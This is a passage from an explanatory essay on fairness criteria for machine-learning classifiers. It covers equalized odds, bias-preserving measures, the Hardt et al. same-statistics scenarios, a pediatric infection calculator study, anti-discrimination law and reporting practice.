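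The coin tosses in equalized odds post-processing help explain the result, because they admit some weaker applicants and reject some stronger ones from the same group. Swapping these applicants would improve the academic preparation of those admitted without changing the number admitted from that group. The researchers proved that almost any distribution of applicants leads to the same problem under this version of equalized odds. The proof doesn't cover demographic parity, which separate thresholds can satisfy without coin tosses. A college that values diversity for its own sake therefore has a reason to consider selection rates, and that reason doesn't extend to equalized odds.

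### Outcomes that record past bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that neither equalized odds nor calibration corrects for bias in the recorded outcomes. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduced those outcomes perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all fall into this category. They also place 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review there, two of them only under a further condition.

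On this view, the impossibility theorems describe a conflict within one family of measures. Choosing between equal error rates and calibration determines how a classifier distributes its errors, measured against the records, but does not involve questioning the records themselves.

In hiring, if the recorded outcome is whether a past manager hired someone, it includes that manager's prejudices. Probation results can also be unfair, though they may look more objective, because some people fail when colleagues treat them badly. These results also don't exist for applicants the firm rejected. Equalized odds permits any difference in selection rates between groups that matches a difference in such records.

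Wachter and colleagues recommend "bias transforming" measures, which a model might fail even if it reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly. These include demographic parity and conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike in a chosen respect, such as salary. Equalized odds is a form of conditional demographic parity that compares people with the same recorded outcome. Wachter and colleagues argue that somebody should have to justify using that outcome as the basis for comparison. Using salary would need justification too, since past discrimination can also affect pay.

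One reply is that records differ in quality, so the argument is stronger for hiring than for lending. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar distinction in criminal justice. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so the two researchers suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which they consider less prone to this error.

Equal selection rates also cannot recover information lost in biased records. In the earlier example of unfair supervisors, half of group B's 1,000 members were good workers, but only 200 had good ratings. Demographic parity would require selecting 500 people from B, as from A. If nothing distinguishes the 300 underrated workers from the other 500 people with bad ratings, only about 112 of the 300 extra offers would go to good workers. B's true positive rate would rise from 0.40 to about 0.63, but better ratings would help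 more.

Wachter and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether the bias in the records is acceptable before adopting a measure that preserves it. They do not claim that every bias transforming measure is appropriate.

### Two scenarios with the same statistics

The data alone cannot determine which measure to target. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary situations, one where a score seems unfair and another where the same score seems reasonable. Both situations have two groups of equal size, with base rates of 88 and 12 percent.

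In the first scenario, the developer has two pieces of information about a loan applicant. One is closely tied to group membership and has no separate connection to repayment, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The other is financial activity, which differs between the groups only because their repayment rates differ. The most accurate score adds the two, so an applicant's ancestry raises or lowers it, which looks like profiling. A score based on financial activity alone satisfies equalized odds and seems fairer.

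In the second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth. It ignores group membership and does not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the developer has to lower the wealthier group's scores and raise the other group's, so equally wealthy people receive different scores.

| | Scenario 1: ancestry and financial activity | Scenario 2: wealth |
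|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Financial activity + group | Wealth |
| Best score under equalized odds | Financial activity | Wealth − group |
| Which score seems fairer | The equalized odds score | Arguably the most accurate score |

Group is coded as +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the outcome, group and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios. In both, group has a correlation of about 0.83 with the most accurate score and 0.76 with repayment. Equalized odds is meant to correct this excess correlation, which is present whether or not correction seems warranted.

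Any test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups therefore gives the same result in both scenarios. In both, the most accurate score passes a calibration test and fails equalized odds, so each test matches intuition in one scenario and conflicts with it in the other. Demographic parity does not help either, because both scores fail it in both scenarios.

Access to the individual features would not be enough to tell which explanation is correct. In these distributions, wealth equals financial activity plus the group term, so a dataset containing all three columns is consistent with either one. Choosing between them requires knowing what the columns mean and what causes repayment. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of equalized odds is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove that a system is unfair.

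### A calculator for infections in young children

In medicine, people often agree on the aim, so the harm each error does can help determine which rate to compare. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Testing a child this young without delay requires an uncomfortable catheter, so the calculator recommends it only when the risk is at least 2 percent. By the threshold formula, this cutoff implies that missing an infection is 49 times as bad as catheterizing a healthy child. At that ratio, unequal true positive rates matter much more than unequal false positive rates, which favors equal opportunity over equalized odds.

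*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the calculator. The 2018 version used race as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. The gap in true positive rates between Black children and others fell from 0.44 to 0.14. Equal opportunity post-processing is also meant to narrow this gap, but here the change was to the model itself.

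To test whether the children were better off, the researchers built a decision tree covering the catheter, antibiotics, resistant infections and return visits. They gave each result a value between 0 and 1 and weighted the values by their estimated probabilities. The average stayed at 0.95. The difference between the two groups' averages fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairness in predictions and fairness in outcomes can differ.

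The study is weaker evidence that closing the gap did no good. The test covered 292 children, 112 of them Black, and a study of that size can easily miss a real change in outcomes. Many individual recommendations did change:

| | Catheter newly recommended | No longer recommended | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Other children | 8 | 35 | 137 |

Averaging over all children also hides what happens to the few who are infected. By the paper's formula, Black children had a slightly higher average under both versions of the calculator, even though the older version was less likely to recommend testing them. A group with a lower estimated risk of infection gets a better average almost regardless of how well the calculator works for the group's infected children. The outcome measure therefore depends on the risk distribution, as error rates do.

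The values came from medical bills. By the paper's figures, an unnecessary catheterization adds about $424, and missing an infection costs about $476 more than catching and treating it. Those two figures alone would put the best threshold at about 47 percent. Anderson and colleagues therefore transformed the costs until the decision tree's two options came out equal at 2 percent, the existing cutoff. Ideally, the values would be used to choose the cutoff. A better analysis would start from the harm to patients, including pain and possible kidney damage, and report outcomes separately for infected and healthy children.

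### The law on group-specific rules

Both post-processing methods use a person's group when they change a decision or score, which can make them unlawful even if their purpose is to reduce inequality.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests, or otherwise altering the results, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If groups A and B in the hiring example were races or sexes and the classifier counted as such a test, the equalized odds rule would violate this prohibition. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender would struggle to defend the race-specific thresholds in the credit score study.

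Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution's equal protection clause. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts apply heightened scrutiny when a government explicitly bases decisions on race or sex. Writing in 2018, they could still cite some race-conscious college admissions as lawful, but the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

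US disparate impact law pushes in the other direction, because it can prohibit a practice that has an unjustified adverse effect on a group even if nobody intended that effect. The proposed withdrawal of federal employment guidelines on disparate impact would give employers less reason to monitor selection rates, but it would not make group-specific cutoffs lawful.

EU law is more open to corrective measures, but it sets limits. Wachter and colleagues (2021) describe the law's aim as substantive equality, which can require changing the conditions that disadvantage a group. Some of the tests that European courts use for indirect discrimination resemble demographic parity. Once a claimant shows a significant disparity, the organization must justify it by a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A developer who relies on equalized odds may therefore still have to justify the remaining gap in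 selection rates.

The law also permits some positive action, even when it disadvantages a historically dominant group. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one. An automatic lower threshold for women would raise much the same problem.

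A single threshold may not avoid treating groups differently, because accurate risk estimates can depend on group membership. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about 55 percent of the time and men with that score about 65 percent, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. One cutoff on that score therefore holds women to a stricter standard of risk. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that took gender into account, but it did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection. Reich and Vijaykumar also use one cutoff for everyone, but their method treats groups differently before applying it, by moving people between scores according to group.

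Using group data to audit a model or choose where to collect better information carries less legal risk than using it to make decisions about individuals. An organization that wants a group-specific rule needs legal advice for its sector and country before fitting the rule.

### What to measure and report

Whichever target a developer picks, the most useful report is a confusion matrix for every group before and after the correction, which comes to 16 counts for two groups. Readers can use these counts to calculate selection rates, both error rates, both predictive values and accuracy, and to see whether a gap closed because results got worse for the better-off group. The counts also show how many people each rate is based on.

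A developer who uses the calibrated variant should report calibration, both generalized error rates, and the confusion matrices at the threshold people will use. Equal average scores can still produce very unequal decisions, as the recruitment example showed.

These tests should use records that were not used to train the model or fit the correction. If the model memorizes its training data, as the random forests described earlier do, the correction should also be fitted on records that were not used for training. Repeating the test on several random splits, and with several random seeds if the method makes random choices, shows how much the results vary. The comparison should also include an unconstrained model with the same objective, which Narla's tests lacked.

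Finally, the developer should record where the outcome labels came from, who judged them reliable, and how each kind of mistake harms the people affected. The two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues show that you can't get this information from a confusion matrix.
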